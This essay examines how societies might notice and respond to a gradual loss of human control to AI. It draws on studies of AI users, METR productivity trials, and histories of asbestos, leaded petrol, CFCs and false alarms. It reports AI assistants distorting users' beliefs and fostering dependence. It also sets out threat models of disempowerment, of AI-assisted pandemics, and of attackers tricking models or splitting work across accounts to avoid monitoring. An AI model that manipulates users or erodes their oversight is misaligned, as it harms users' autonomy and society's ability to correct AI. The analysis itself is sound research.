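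Such events can also mislead. Most people who saw the lake graphs wrongly believed that there had been a sudden jump. If the public came to believe that a long decline had begun in one dramatic year, it might blame whoever was in office then and repeal whatever law had passed, without addressing the actual cause.

### How users rate their own conversations

The most extensive evidence about AI users comes from *Who's in Charge?*, which examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for three ways a conversation might weaken someone's control over their own life: by leading them to believe something false, to leave moral judgements to the AI, or to leave personal decisions and actions to it. Claude classified the conversations, and in a check, over 95 percent of its classifications were within one step of human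 ratings on a four-step scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might seriously distort someone's view of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations. That would still be about 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of one of the three kinds, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

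The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Users rated conversations with a moderate or severe risk more favourably than average, even when the conversation showed that they had adopted a false belief. But ratings were much lower than average when users had acted on the AI's advice in a way that went against their own values. Typically, these users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and regretted it at once, and some wrote "It wasn't me".

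A likely reason for the difference is that bad actions get a response. Someone who sends an ill-judged message to a former partner may be blocked within the hour, while someone who comes to believe in a conspiracy may never get a clear sign of being wrong. Most of the people in the study who had come to believe in one kept believing it. A gradual loss of influence over institutions is more like the false belief, since no one tells voters that their votes now matter less.

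These ratings call for caution because people who give a thumbs up or down are not typical users, and the researchers could see regret only if the user went back to the conversation to express it. A high rating may also reflect a sensible wish to defer to the AI, as a patient might defer to a good doctor. *Who's in Charge?* does not treat every lost skill as a loss of control. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars may be no worse off if they have satellite navigation.

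The users had mostly asked for the verdicts and ready-made messages they got, and they seldom pushed back. So they knew they were handing over decisions, but some did not notice the effect on their own beliefs. The share of worrying conversations in the rated sample rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why.

### Lost skill

After about ten minutes of help from AI, people can do worse without it, and give up more often, than people who never had it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found this in randomised experiments with 1,222 people on tasks such as arithmetic and reading comprehension, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*.

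In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, 354 people solved 12 fraction problems, some with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems to solve alone. Those who had used AI solved 57 percent of these and skipped 20 percent, while the others solved 73 percent and skipped 11 percent. In a second experiment with 667 people, the gap in problems solved was much smaller, at 71 percent against 77. This result is probably more reliable, because the second experiment screened participants for ability beforehand and gave both groups a sidebar.

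Since people don't forget fractions in ten minutes, the researchers' explanation is that AI gets them used to immediate answers and they lose patience with hard problems. The experiments were too short to show whether months of use would have a larger effect, but they do show why a loss of this kind would be hard to notice. A person who struggles with a problem cannot tell how well they would have done if they had never used AI. The researchers could tell only because they had a second group for comparison, which nobody has in daily life.

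Something similar may happen to experienced professionals. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported that after clinics in Poland introduced AI, their endoscopists found precancerous growths in a smaller share of the colonoscopies they did without it. The study compared results before and after the change and was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall. A loss like this is hard to notice at the time because patients do not know when a growth has been missed, and it took a comparison of records to reveal the pattern.

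### Developers who misjudged their speed

In early 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested whether software developers can tell if AI helps them. Developers might be good judges of this because they use AI all day and can time their work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the study, in which 16 developers did 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. A simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task.

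In a small trial, experienced developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Tasks actually took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, though the true slowdown could have been anywhere from 2 to 39 percent. Outside experts also expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39 percent and machine learning researchers 38 percent. The developers were judging work they had just done, and on average they still mistook a slowdown for a speedup.

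That slowdown has since ended. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) found that people using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using its older Opus 4.6 did in eight. METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. It estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with most of the current acceleration, as Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on the method. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR found it hard to say how much AI had changed the company's work.

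It is less clear whether people still misjudge the effect as badly. *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity* (METR, 2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. They estimated a smaller increase in the value of their work, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR could check public work by two of the people who reported the most extreme gains, and was confident that both had overstated them. But the only study it knew of that compared beliefs about the effect with measurements in the same people was its own 2025 trial.

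People may overestimate the benefit partly because they see the part of the work where AI helps most. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools raised developers' coding activity by up to 180 percent but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Developers see the extra code right away, but the delays happen later and often affect someone else.

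METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. METR tentatively attributes this to staff knowing about the 2025 result and correcting for it, although they may have overcorrected or may do different work. If this explanation is right, people can learn to distrust their impressions once they have seen a measurement.

Such measurements are getting harder to make because many developers no longer want to work without AI. METR repeated its trial with 57 developers starting in August 2025. With AI, tasks took 18 percent less time for developers from the first trial and 4 percent less for new ones, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR (2026) explains in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the true benefit was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part and 30 to 50 percent of participants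 held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer compared going back to working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to an Uber.

These developers had noticed that they depended on AI, said so openly, and saw no reason to give it up. But their reluctance to work without it deprived METR of part of the comparison it needed to measure how AI affected their work. The same could happen across an entire public service. Once every tax office uses AI for every assessment, nobody can easily find out how well a tax office would manage without it.

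### From individuals to institutions

None of these studies measured control over an institution. Someone who lets Claude write a love letter, for example, has not lost any influence over parliament. *Who's in Charge?* argues for a link between its findings and Kulveit and colleagues' account of gradual disempowerment, but presents no data on that link. The evidence on perception also gives some indication of how long people would take to see and believe a danger, but very little of how long they would take to agree and act.

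The best reason to think a society could notice slow change better than its members do is that it doesn't have to rely on their memories. People on Twitter quickly got used to unusual temperatures, but anyone can look up how warm a given week was in 1985, and scientists established that the climate was warming without relying on people's impressions of the weather. If somebody is keeping records, poor public perception need not delay recognition much, but it is more likely to delay resistance. Moore and colleagues point out that policy tends to advance when the public is paying attention, and that experts can do little without that attention.

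Human control over institutions, however, has no obvious equivalent of a thermometer. A historian could perhaps reconstruct how often ministers overruled their advisers in 1985, but only from scattered papers and recollections, like Pauly's story about the tuna. Many people tell pollsters that AI concerns them, but someone can fear AI in general and still not notice that their own office can no longer work without it. Professional observers can miss gradual change too, since Pauly was describing a shift in the baseline of the scientists who counted the fish.

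Pauly's version of the problem probably applies to institutions better than the studies of individuals do, because institutions replace their staff much faster than societies replace a generation. In a hypothetical office that brings in AI and loses a fifth of its staff each year, about a third of the people who did the work without AI are still there after five years, and about a tenth after ten. The new recruits never knew how the office used to reach its decisions.

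## How long societies took to act on earlier slow hazards

Someone usually noticed the slow hazards of the past century early, often decades before anyone stopped them. The European Environment Agency collected such histories in the two volumes of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001 and 2013), which trace hazards such as asbestos, leaded petrol and mad cow disease from the first credible warning to effective action. *Twelve late lessons*, the agency's summary of the first volume, puts the gap at years or decades in many cases and at over a century in some.

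### Asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879 and developed over 100 products from it within twenty years. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, jagged particles like glass. Two other women inspectors gave similar warnings in 1909 and 1910, in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians and officials. Gee and Greenberg recount in *Asbestos* that people in authority ignored the inspectors' warnings, although nobody had refuted them.

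In 1906 Montague Murray, a London doctor, told a government inquiry into industrial diseases about a patient of 33 who had worked with asbestos for 14 years. The man had said he was the only survivor of ten people in his workroom and that the others had died at around thirty. But Murray had also heard that factories now took more trouble to keep the dust down. The inquiry left asbestos off its list, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. That same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work, also with little effect.

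Britain's Factory Department pressed for better ventilation in asbestos factories, but its inquiries in 1912 and 1917 found too little evidence to justify further action. By 1918, however, insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers because they assumed that conditions in the industry were harmful.

In 1930 two British government inspectors published the first health study of asbestos workers, which covered 363 people. Of those who had worked with asbestos for 20 years or more, 66 percent had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs. The true share was probably higher, because the study left out people who had become too ill to work. Parliament responded in 1931 with the world's first rules on asbestos dust, but they covered only part of the manufacturing process, and the authorities brought just two prosecutions under them in the next 37 years.

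Then doctors found that asbestos also caused cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a factory in Rochdale had ten times the normal risk of lung cancer. The company's directors had tried to suppress the result. Five years later, researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a rare cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough, and some of the victims had only played on waste dumps as children. Most experts accepted the link by 1964, yet Britain's new rules of 1969 took no account of cancer. The government tightened them in the 1980s after a television documentary about Alice Jefferson, who had developed mesothelioma at 47 after working in an asbestos plant for a few months. Britain adopted a full ban in 1998. It took effect in 1999 alongside an EU ban, 101 years after Deane's report.

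Part of the delay arose because asbestos takes 10 to 40 years to make people ill, and factories generally became less dusty over that time. Whenever workers fell ill, officials could blame past conditions and say that current ones were safe, and nobody could prove them wrong for another generation. Murray had made this argument in 1906. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers reassured themselves by pointing to the healthy pensioners who came to the annual party, overlooking those who had died. Deane had also described this error, in 1898.

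The Netherlands banned asbestos in 1993. A study for Greenpeace Netherlands estimated that a ban in 1965, when the evidence on mesothelioma was already widely accepted, would have spared about 34,000 of the 52,600 victims expected between 1969 and 2030 and saved 41 billion guilders. Greenpeace had an interest in a high number, and the study didn't establish how easily the country could have managed without asbestos in 1965. Asbestos was useful for protecting buildings against fire and in car brakes. In 1967 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, said it would be ludicrous to outlaw asbestos everywhere. But Gee and Greenberg note that the journal offered little evidence that asbestos was irreplaceable, and that substitutes for most uses existed by the 1970s.

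### Leaded petrol, the ozone layer and the climate

Experts warned about leaded petrol before most drivers had used it. Needleman and Gee describe in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* how a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would collect in busy streets. The service raised this with General Motors, which wanted to add lead to petrol to stop engines from knocking. The company's chemist Thomas Midgley replied that it had considered the matter very seriously, though it had no experimental data. In 1924 about a dozen workers who made the additive died, and newspapers printed pictures of others in straitjackets.

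The US government held a conference on leaded petrol in May 1925 that lasted less than seven hours. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, predicted that lead poisoning would spread so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government recognised the danger. A committee then studied 252 people over seven months and found no good grounds for a ban. It warned that wider use might bring different results and urged the Public Health Service to keep investigating. The service never did, and the industry funded all research on the lead additive for the next 40 years.

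The industry's leading scientist, Robert Kehoe, found lead even in the bodies of farmers in a remote Mexican village and concluded that it was natural and therefore harmless. His baseline had shifted, like that of the fisheries scientists Pauly described, but a company was paying for his work. According to Kovarik, a historian of the subject, the geochemist Clair Patterson argued in 1965 that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Independent researchers showed that people carried hundreds of times more lead than people did before the industrial revolution.

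The United States finally gave up leaded petrol in the 1970s only partly for health reasons. Lead also ruined catalytic converters, the devices that clean a car's exhaust. According to the Oxford Lead Symposium, the Environmental Protection Agency added health grounds partly because it feared that someone would invent a converter that tolerated lead. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that national surveys from 1976 onwards found that lead in people's blood fell closely in line with lead in petrol.

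Midgley also invented chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. They seemed safer than the chemicals they replaced, and for decades nobody suspected that they could affect the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the layer, and called for a boycott. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) charts the effects of the boycott and the later treaty. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, and 20 countries signed a framework convention in March 1985, according to the chronology in *Ozone and CFC's*. The same year, Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica, which they had found during general research.

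Governments agreed to cut CFCs in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, and in March 1989 ministers in Brussels accepted a complete phase-out. The United Nations estimates that acting from 1987 prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts (cited by CHE, a health and environment network, 2013). But Farman, in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, credited the outcome to "good fortune rather than good judgement".

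Climate policy has been much slower. In 1965 scientific advisers warned the US president that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels could change the climate. In the climate convention of 1992, governments promised not to use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for delay, and by 1995 the United Nations' climate panel had found a discernible human influence on the climate. Many countries have since cut their emissions, but the world emitted over 50 percent more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 1992.

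| Hazard | First credible warning | Strong evidence | Effective action | Years from warning to action | Years from strong evidence to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos (Britain) | 1898 | 1930 for asbestosis, 1964 for mesothelioma | 1999, full ban | 101 | 69 or 35 |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1922 | 1965 | Mid-1970s, start of phase-out | About 50 | About 10 |
| CFCs (worldwide) | 1974 | 1985 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 | 2 |
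| Climate change (worldwide) | 1965 | 1995 | Still partial in 2026 | 61 so far | 31 so far |

These dates depend on what counts as credible, strong and effective. Counting the British rules of 1931 as effective would put the asbestos delay at 33 years. But it is hard to choose dates that would make asbestos or climate policy look quick. Much time also passed after the evidence was strong. Britain took 32 years to establish that asbestos dust scarred workers' lungs and another 69 to ban asbestos.

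### Why governments acted faster on CFCs

CFCs differed from the other hazards in ways that probably helped. People could picture the danger, as a hole in the sky and a spray can on the bathroom shelf. Relatively few chemical companies made CFCs, so governments knew whom to bargain with and could keep track of production. And there were substitutes, at least for spray cans. Johnson & Johnson took CFCs out of its aerosols in 1977, eight years before anyone reported the hole, according to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*

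The American aerosol ban and the 1985 convention both came before Farman's team published its findings, so the picture of an ozone hole cannot explain these first steps. The picture probably did more to turn limited cuts into a complete phase-out.

Leaded petrol is an awkward comparison with CFCs, because in 1925 it seemed to have all the same advantages. Newspapers printed pictures of workers in straitjackets, a few closely linked companies controlled the additive, and engineers knew that alcohol would also stop engine knock. Action still took about fifty years. One difference is that the straitjackets showed a danger to factory workers, and the industry persuaded people that the general public was safe. Alcohol was also likely to be much less profitable for the companies that sold lead, whereas the makers of CFCs could hope to sell the replacements.

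Even a single producer can keep causing harm long after the harm is discovered. In 1956 Japanese researchers identified a severe neurological disease among people who ate fish from Minamata Bay, and traced it to waste from one chemical factory. The government put industrial growth first, and the factory kept discharging mercury until 1968, according to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013).

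A vivid image of the hazard, few producers and a good substitute all seem to help societies act sooner, but the substitute may matter most if the existing producers can profit from it. These are guesses from a handful of cases.

### Where the time went

Some hazards went unnoticed because nobody tested for them. British officials identified mad cow disease in 1986 and kept reassuring the public that there was no evidence of various dangers. But they did not begin testing whether cows passed the disease to their calves until 1989, and the tests showed that they did. At the time, the favoured explanation was that cattle had caught a similar disease from sheep, but experiments on whether this could happen started only in 1996.

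More often, somebody had seen the danger and someone with a stake in it disputed it. When the makers of leaded petrol paid a government bureau to test their additive on animals, the contract let them comment on and approve the reports before publication. The bureau also agreed to write "ethyl" instead of "lead". Henderson had refused to do research on such terms, and soon lost a long-standing contract with the bureau. By 1936 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered competitors to stop describing leaded petrol as dangerous. Companies weren't always alone in disputing a danger. Asbestos workers had some reason to side with their employers because they needed their jobs.

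Honest people also disagreed about how much proof they needed. At the 1925 conference, public health experts wanted the industry to show that leaded petrol was safe, while the industry wanted them to show that it was dangerous. Without evidence either way, the side that had to supply the proof would lose. *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes several standards of proof, from a scientifically based suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt, and urges decision-makers to state which one they are using. A suspicion was enough for the asbestos insurers of 1918, but the Factory Department wanted more and apparently never said how much.

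Any standard of proof is easier to meet when the harm is unusual. Regulators acted quite quickly on vinyl chloride, used to make plastics, and on DBCP, a pesticide that made male workers infertile. In each case, four to seven patients were enough to prompt action, because the conditions were rare and doctors could trace them to one cause. It was harder to prove that asbestos caused lung cancer, because heavy smokers got the disease too.

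Finally, change costs money, and the people who would have to pay are rarely those who suffer the harm. Turner Brothers, the British asbestos company, made almost £9 million in profit in 1965 while still paying the widows of workers with asbestosis about £1 a week, an amount it had set in the 1930s. Cost can matter a lot even without a dispute over proof. Governments agreed in the climate convention that they did not need full certainty to act, but most of the delay in acting on climate change has come since then.

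The agency drew twelve lessons from the first volume, which match these four causes roughly as follows:

| Cause of delay | The agency's advice |
|---|---|
| Not seen | Allow for ignorance as well as known risks; monitor health and the environment over the long term; look for blind spots; help scientific disciplines to learn from each other; study conditions in the real world; use lay and local knowledge |
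| Disputed by interested parties | Keep regulators independent; consider the assumptions and values of different groups; examine the claimed benefits as closely as the risks |
| No agreed standard of proof | Act on reasonable grounds for concern, without waiting for endless analysis |
| Cost of change | Compare alternatives and favour diverse, adaptable technologies; remove institutional obstacles to learning and action |

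Half of this advice is about recognising the danger, although in the worst cases people recognised it early and then argued about it. The second volume partly corrects this imbalance. *More or less precaution?* lists seven barriers to acting on early warnings, starting with opposition from powerful corporations, and classes three of them as mainly matters of political and economic power.

### False alarms

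Acting on a false warning wastes money, frightens people for nothing and damages regulators' credibility, which makes the next danger harder to deal with, as Mazur of Syracuse University points out. The first volume of *Late lessons* contains no cases of false warnings. Its editors asked industry for examples of precautions that had proved unnecessary, but found none of the replies suitable.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, went looking for false alarms. They searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that somebody had called one. They accepted four. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, later published the full list in the agency's second volume. It breaks down like this:

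- 32 cases were undecided, such as whether mobile phones cause brain tumours.
- 28 were real risks. The list of supposed false alarms included both the ozone layer and global warming.
- 11 were alarms on which no regulator had acted, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine causes autism.
- 7 were cases in which critics had considered only one of several risks. With nuclear power, for example, they had looked at accidents and radiation but not at waste.
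- 6 were trade-offs between risks. Nitrites in cured meat can form substances that cause cancer, but they also prevent botulism.
- 4 were false alarms.

Swine flu was probably the most costly of the four. In early 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. Officials suspended the programme after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December there were reports of 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths. The flu epidemic never came. People filed over 4,100 lawsuits over the vaccine, and the government paid out $83 million.

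Hansen and Tickner do not think Ford's decision was obviously wrong given what scientists knew. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic, and the committee never properly discussed this option. Some members reportedly thought distributing the vaccine would take too long once people were falling ill.

The other three did less damage. In 1971 the US government encouraged farmers to plant extra maize to guard against a crop disease that turned out to be milder than feared. It also required a cancer warning on the sweetener saccharin because it caused tumours in rats, and delayed food irradiation for years.

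In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) liked the idea of the study but objected that the researchers called many risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For instance, they counted the fact that a company had contaminated its own product, or that scientists knew of no safe level of exposure, as evidence of a real risk. They also treated deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proven causes. Under these criteria, even a nonexistent risk could count as real, which might be why the researchers found so few false alarms.

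The acid rain case shows that Cox has a good point. Critics had said that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. A 1996 government assessment found that most forests were not known to be harmed, but that some sensitive mountain forests were. Hansen and Tickner therefore count acid rain as a real risk. That is fair, but their categories have no place for a warning that is true but badly exaggerated.

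Their definition of a false alarm is also demanding. A regulator must have acted on the warning, and there must later be at least "high confidence", meaning 67 percent or more, that the risk did not exist, which is hard to prove. The MMR scare does not count because governments kept recommending the vaccine. But many British parents stopped giving it to their children, so a study of how a whole society responds to warnings would count the scare as a harmful false alarm.

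Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published their list so that others could try. False alarms would stay at about 5 percent of the list if none of the 32 undecided cases turned out to be one, but would rise to 41 percent if all of them did. The study shows that critics often call a warning false long before anyone can know, but it does not establish that false alarms are rare.

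### Which cases get into the books

The European Environment Agency's two volumes show how societies missed warnings, but not how often they did. All the case studies in the first volume were missed alarms, and only five of the 34 across both volumes describe precautionary action. A danger that regulators stop early leaves few victims and little for historians to write about, so the typical delay is probably shorter than these books suggest. The choice of authors also matters, since most of them, as the agency acknowledges, took part in the events they describe. For example, Farman wrote the chapter on the ozone layer, and Greenberg had helped to set up the first register of mesothelioma cases.

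The 88 alleged false alarms have the opposite bias, since most come from a few writers who thought regulators overreact. Combining the two collections would not fix the problem, because nobody knows how many warnings each was drawn from.

It would be better to start with warnings as people heard them at the time, then find out which were true. Mazur did something like this with 31 controversies between 1948 and 1971. According to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*, the cases came from an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, so Mazur did not pick them to suit a conclusion. But Lawless had found over 200 episodes in the news and had no firm criteria for the 45 he chose. He also left out unsafe working conditions, so a report like Lucy Deane's would not have qualified.

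### What this means for AI

These histories give a rough idea of how people behave once a credible warning exists, but we can't use them to judge whether the warnings about AI are correct. In 1976, many experts thought swine flu could be as dangerous as the 1918 flu, but no pandemic followed.

Early public warnings are not a good reason to expect society to respond faster to AI, because asbestos and leaded petrol had them too. Deane's findings appeared in official reports, and Henderson spoke at a government conference. It is more unusual that some of the warnings about AI come from the industry itself. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement that AI could pose a risk of extinction, and it is hard to imagine the asbestos companies doing anything similar. This should make it easier for people to believe that there is a danger, but it may not help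 them agree on what to do, since a company can accept the danger in general and still oppose every particular limit on its products.

The lengths of these delays are a poor guide to AI. Asbestos takes decades to make people ill, while an AI system can misbehave on the day of its release. On the other hand, there may be much less time to respond. Governments took 13 years to agree on cuts to CFCs, the fastest response of the four main cases, and Benjamin Todd suggested that gradual disempowerment might take only five to ten years. If he is right, a response as fast as the one on CFCs would come too late.

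Fast change may also give AI developers an excuse that asbestos factory owners used. The owners could always say that the sick had breathed the dust of an earlier time. AI developers replace their models every few months, so by the time researchers have studied a model carefully, its developer can say, sometimes correctly, that the new one is different.

AI has only some of the features that may have helped countries phase out CFCs. Few companies make advanced chips, so governments would know where to start regulating. But a gradual loss of control produces no image as clear as the hole in the ozone layer, and replacing AI would mean having people do the work again, which gets harder as they lose their skills.

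The most important difference from a loss of control over AI is that societies could still respond late to all of these hazards. Britain was able to ban asbestos after a century of delay because asbestos had not weakened Parliament's power to pass laws. The ban came too late for those who were already ill, but it protected people after them. A society that took as long to respond to a loss of control over AI might no longer have the means to act.

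## Whether a sudden incident would serve as a warning

Many people expect a smaller disaster to alert society to the danger before AI causes a larger one. A sudden incident can fill the news in a way a slow rise in lung disease never did. But it would help only if people drew the right lesson from it and still had time to act.

### The missing fire alarm

A ringing fire alarm is fairly poor evidence of a fire. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, could not recall any alarm that had signalled a real fire, and thought smoke from under a door would be a better reason to leave. Yet people respond more readily to the alarm. Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that they do so because an alarm makes it socially safe to act. Everyone knows that the others have heard it too, so nobody looks foolish for walking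 out.

The argument relies on an experiment that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley published in 1968. They asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then let smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who were alone, 75 percent reported the smoke. When a student sat with two actors who pretended not to care, only 10 percent did. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke, even when it was thick enough to make them cough.

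Three people should be more likely than one to raise the alarm. If each of the three had acted as readily as a student alone, the chance that at least one would report the smoke would have been

*1 − 0.25³ ≈ 0.98.*

In fact, someone reported it in three of the eight groups, or 38 percent. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is very large.

Yudkowsky's explanation is embarrassment. Each student tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only calm faces. Katja Grace (2021) points out in a reply to Yudkowsky that Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, in which people see that others are relaxed and conclude that the smoke is harmless. If the same thing happens with AI, the two explanations call for different remedies. People who wrongly believe they are safe need better evidence, while people who are afraid of looking silly may already have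 enough and be waiting for someone else to act first.

People in groups do sometimes intervene. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of videos of public conflicts in three places, in which at least one bystander stepped in about 90 percent of the time. Help was most likely when the most people were present. But a street fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent might be steam. The early signs of a loss of control over AI would probably be ambiguous, like the smoke.

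### Would anyone agree on what the signs mean?

Yudkowsky predicted that no event short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would make everyone agree that AGI was close. Even the people who build a technology can badly misjudge how close it is, because until they see how to do it, it feels about as difficult whether success is fifty years away or two. In 1901 Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, two years before he and his brother achieved it. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he oversaw the first one.

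Achievements in AI are also ambiguous. When IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but they also learned that a machine could play chess without much general intelligence. People can say of each new achievement that it didn't take much general intelligence either, and they have sometimes been right.

Yudkowsky's prediction has only partly held up. He imagined sceptics pointing out, shortly before AGI arrived, that no AI could hold a sensible conversation, but AI systems have been able to do that for some time. It is also no longer embarrassing to worry about AI in public, since the heads of leading AI companies have done so, though no single event brought about this change.

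That is closer to what Grace expected. She thinks people rarely wait for an alarm before they act on a danger. Evidence builds up, people discuss it, and a few speak out early despite the embarrassment, which makes it easier for others to follow. She also doubts that real fire alarms work as Yudkowsky describes. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in a group stayed in their seats even though an alarm was ringing. Ten people died in a fire at a Woolworths department store in 1979, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had reportedly wanted to finish their meals.

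A reader commenting on *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* suggests that fire alarms work partly because schools drill children to respond to them. If so, a society could in principle practise its response to an AI incident too.

Yudkowsky seems right that no single sign will settle the argument, but that doesn't mean people will do nothing. Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment slows the response, and people could lose control by responding too slowly.

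### Eight conditions for a useful warning

In August 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to the development of more capable general AI set out eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to bring about effective action:

1. Likely: the event could plausibly happen, given what people know now.
2. Timely: it comes early enough for a response to prevent the larger danger.
3. Visceral: it makes a strong impression.
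4. Sudden: it happens quickly enough for people to share a moment of alarm.
5. Unexpected: it differs enough from what people already believed to make them think again.
6. Attributed to AI: people believe that AI was responsible, whether or not it was.
7. Backlash: people want to restrain AI development, rather than use more AI to deal with the problem.
8. Response available: somebody has a workable policy ready, and well-placed people are prepared to argue for it.

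An event can meet most of these conditions and still fail as a warning. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an incident had an 80 percent chance of meeting each of the eight conditions, independently of the others. The chance that it met all eight would be 0.8⁸, or about 17 percent. With five independent incidents, the chance that at least one met all eight would rise to 1 − (1 − 0.17)⁵, or about 60 percent.

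Real incidents would not be independent. A severe one would probably be visceral, sudden and unexpected all at once, so 17 percent may be too low. But each incident makes the next one less surprising, so five incidents may be much less likely to provide a warning than the calculation implies.

The backlash condition is the most debatable, because it assumes that restraining AI is the right response. Someone who thinks society mainly needs better computer security would count a cyberattack as a successful warning if it led to better security. That is reasonable if the danger is hackers, but better defences against hackers wouldn't necessarily prevent a loss of control. People could still be unable to stop or redirect the AI systems they depend on, particularly if AI runs the defences.

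### A pandemic that AI helped to cause

A pandemic is often the first example people think of, and it easily meets several of the conditions. It is plausible because AI systems can already help more people develop dangerous pathogens, and the safeguards against this are imperfect. It would also be sudden and frightening, and most people would not expect it.

The response to an incident might not come in time, however. If the incident were a severe pandemic, governments would have little attention to spare for AI policy, while AI companies might carry on more or less as before. The time left to respond could then run out during the disaster.

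It would also be hard to show that AI was involved. Scientists still disagree about how COVID-19 began and have not established where the 1918 flu came from. A pathogen designed with AI's help might carry no trace of that help. The company that ran the AI system could search its records, but it might not have kept the conversation, or might prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could also divide the work among several accounts and models, or use a model that nobody monitors.

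Even if investigators proved that AI had helped the attacker, the public might conclude that it needed more AI. Companies have long promoted AI as a tool for medicine, and doctors and researchers would probably be using it to fight the disease. *Will there be warning shots?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025), an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes how AI companies might defend themselves. They could say that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, so responsible companies should hurry to build better defences. If the attacker had tricked a model into helping, they could say that a more intelligent model would have noticed the trick.

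COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths, gives some idea of how societies respond to such a shock. Governments have since done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic, whether by stockpiling protective equipment, planning how to distribute vaccines, monitoring wastewater or cleaning indoor air.

*Will there be warning shots?* concentrates on gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make viruses more lethal or better at spreading. Some biosecurity experts had worried for years that a dangerous virus might escape from a laboratory, and after 2020 it was at least possible that one had. Yet in August 2025 the research was continuing largely without restriction around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop funding it. Even a small chance that research had led to millions of deaths might seem reason enough to ban the riskiest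 experiments, especially since few scientists do them.

One likely reason is that nobody could settle how the pandemic began, so there was no agreed cause to remove. The question also became political, and according to the supplement, this may have made restrictions harder to introduce than before the pandemic. A third reason may be that most of the effort went into the pandemic already under way. Governments closed schools and bought vaccines on a huge scale, but once the emergency was over, the next pandemic was a hypothetical danger again, and preventing it had to compete with other spending.

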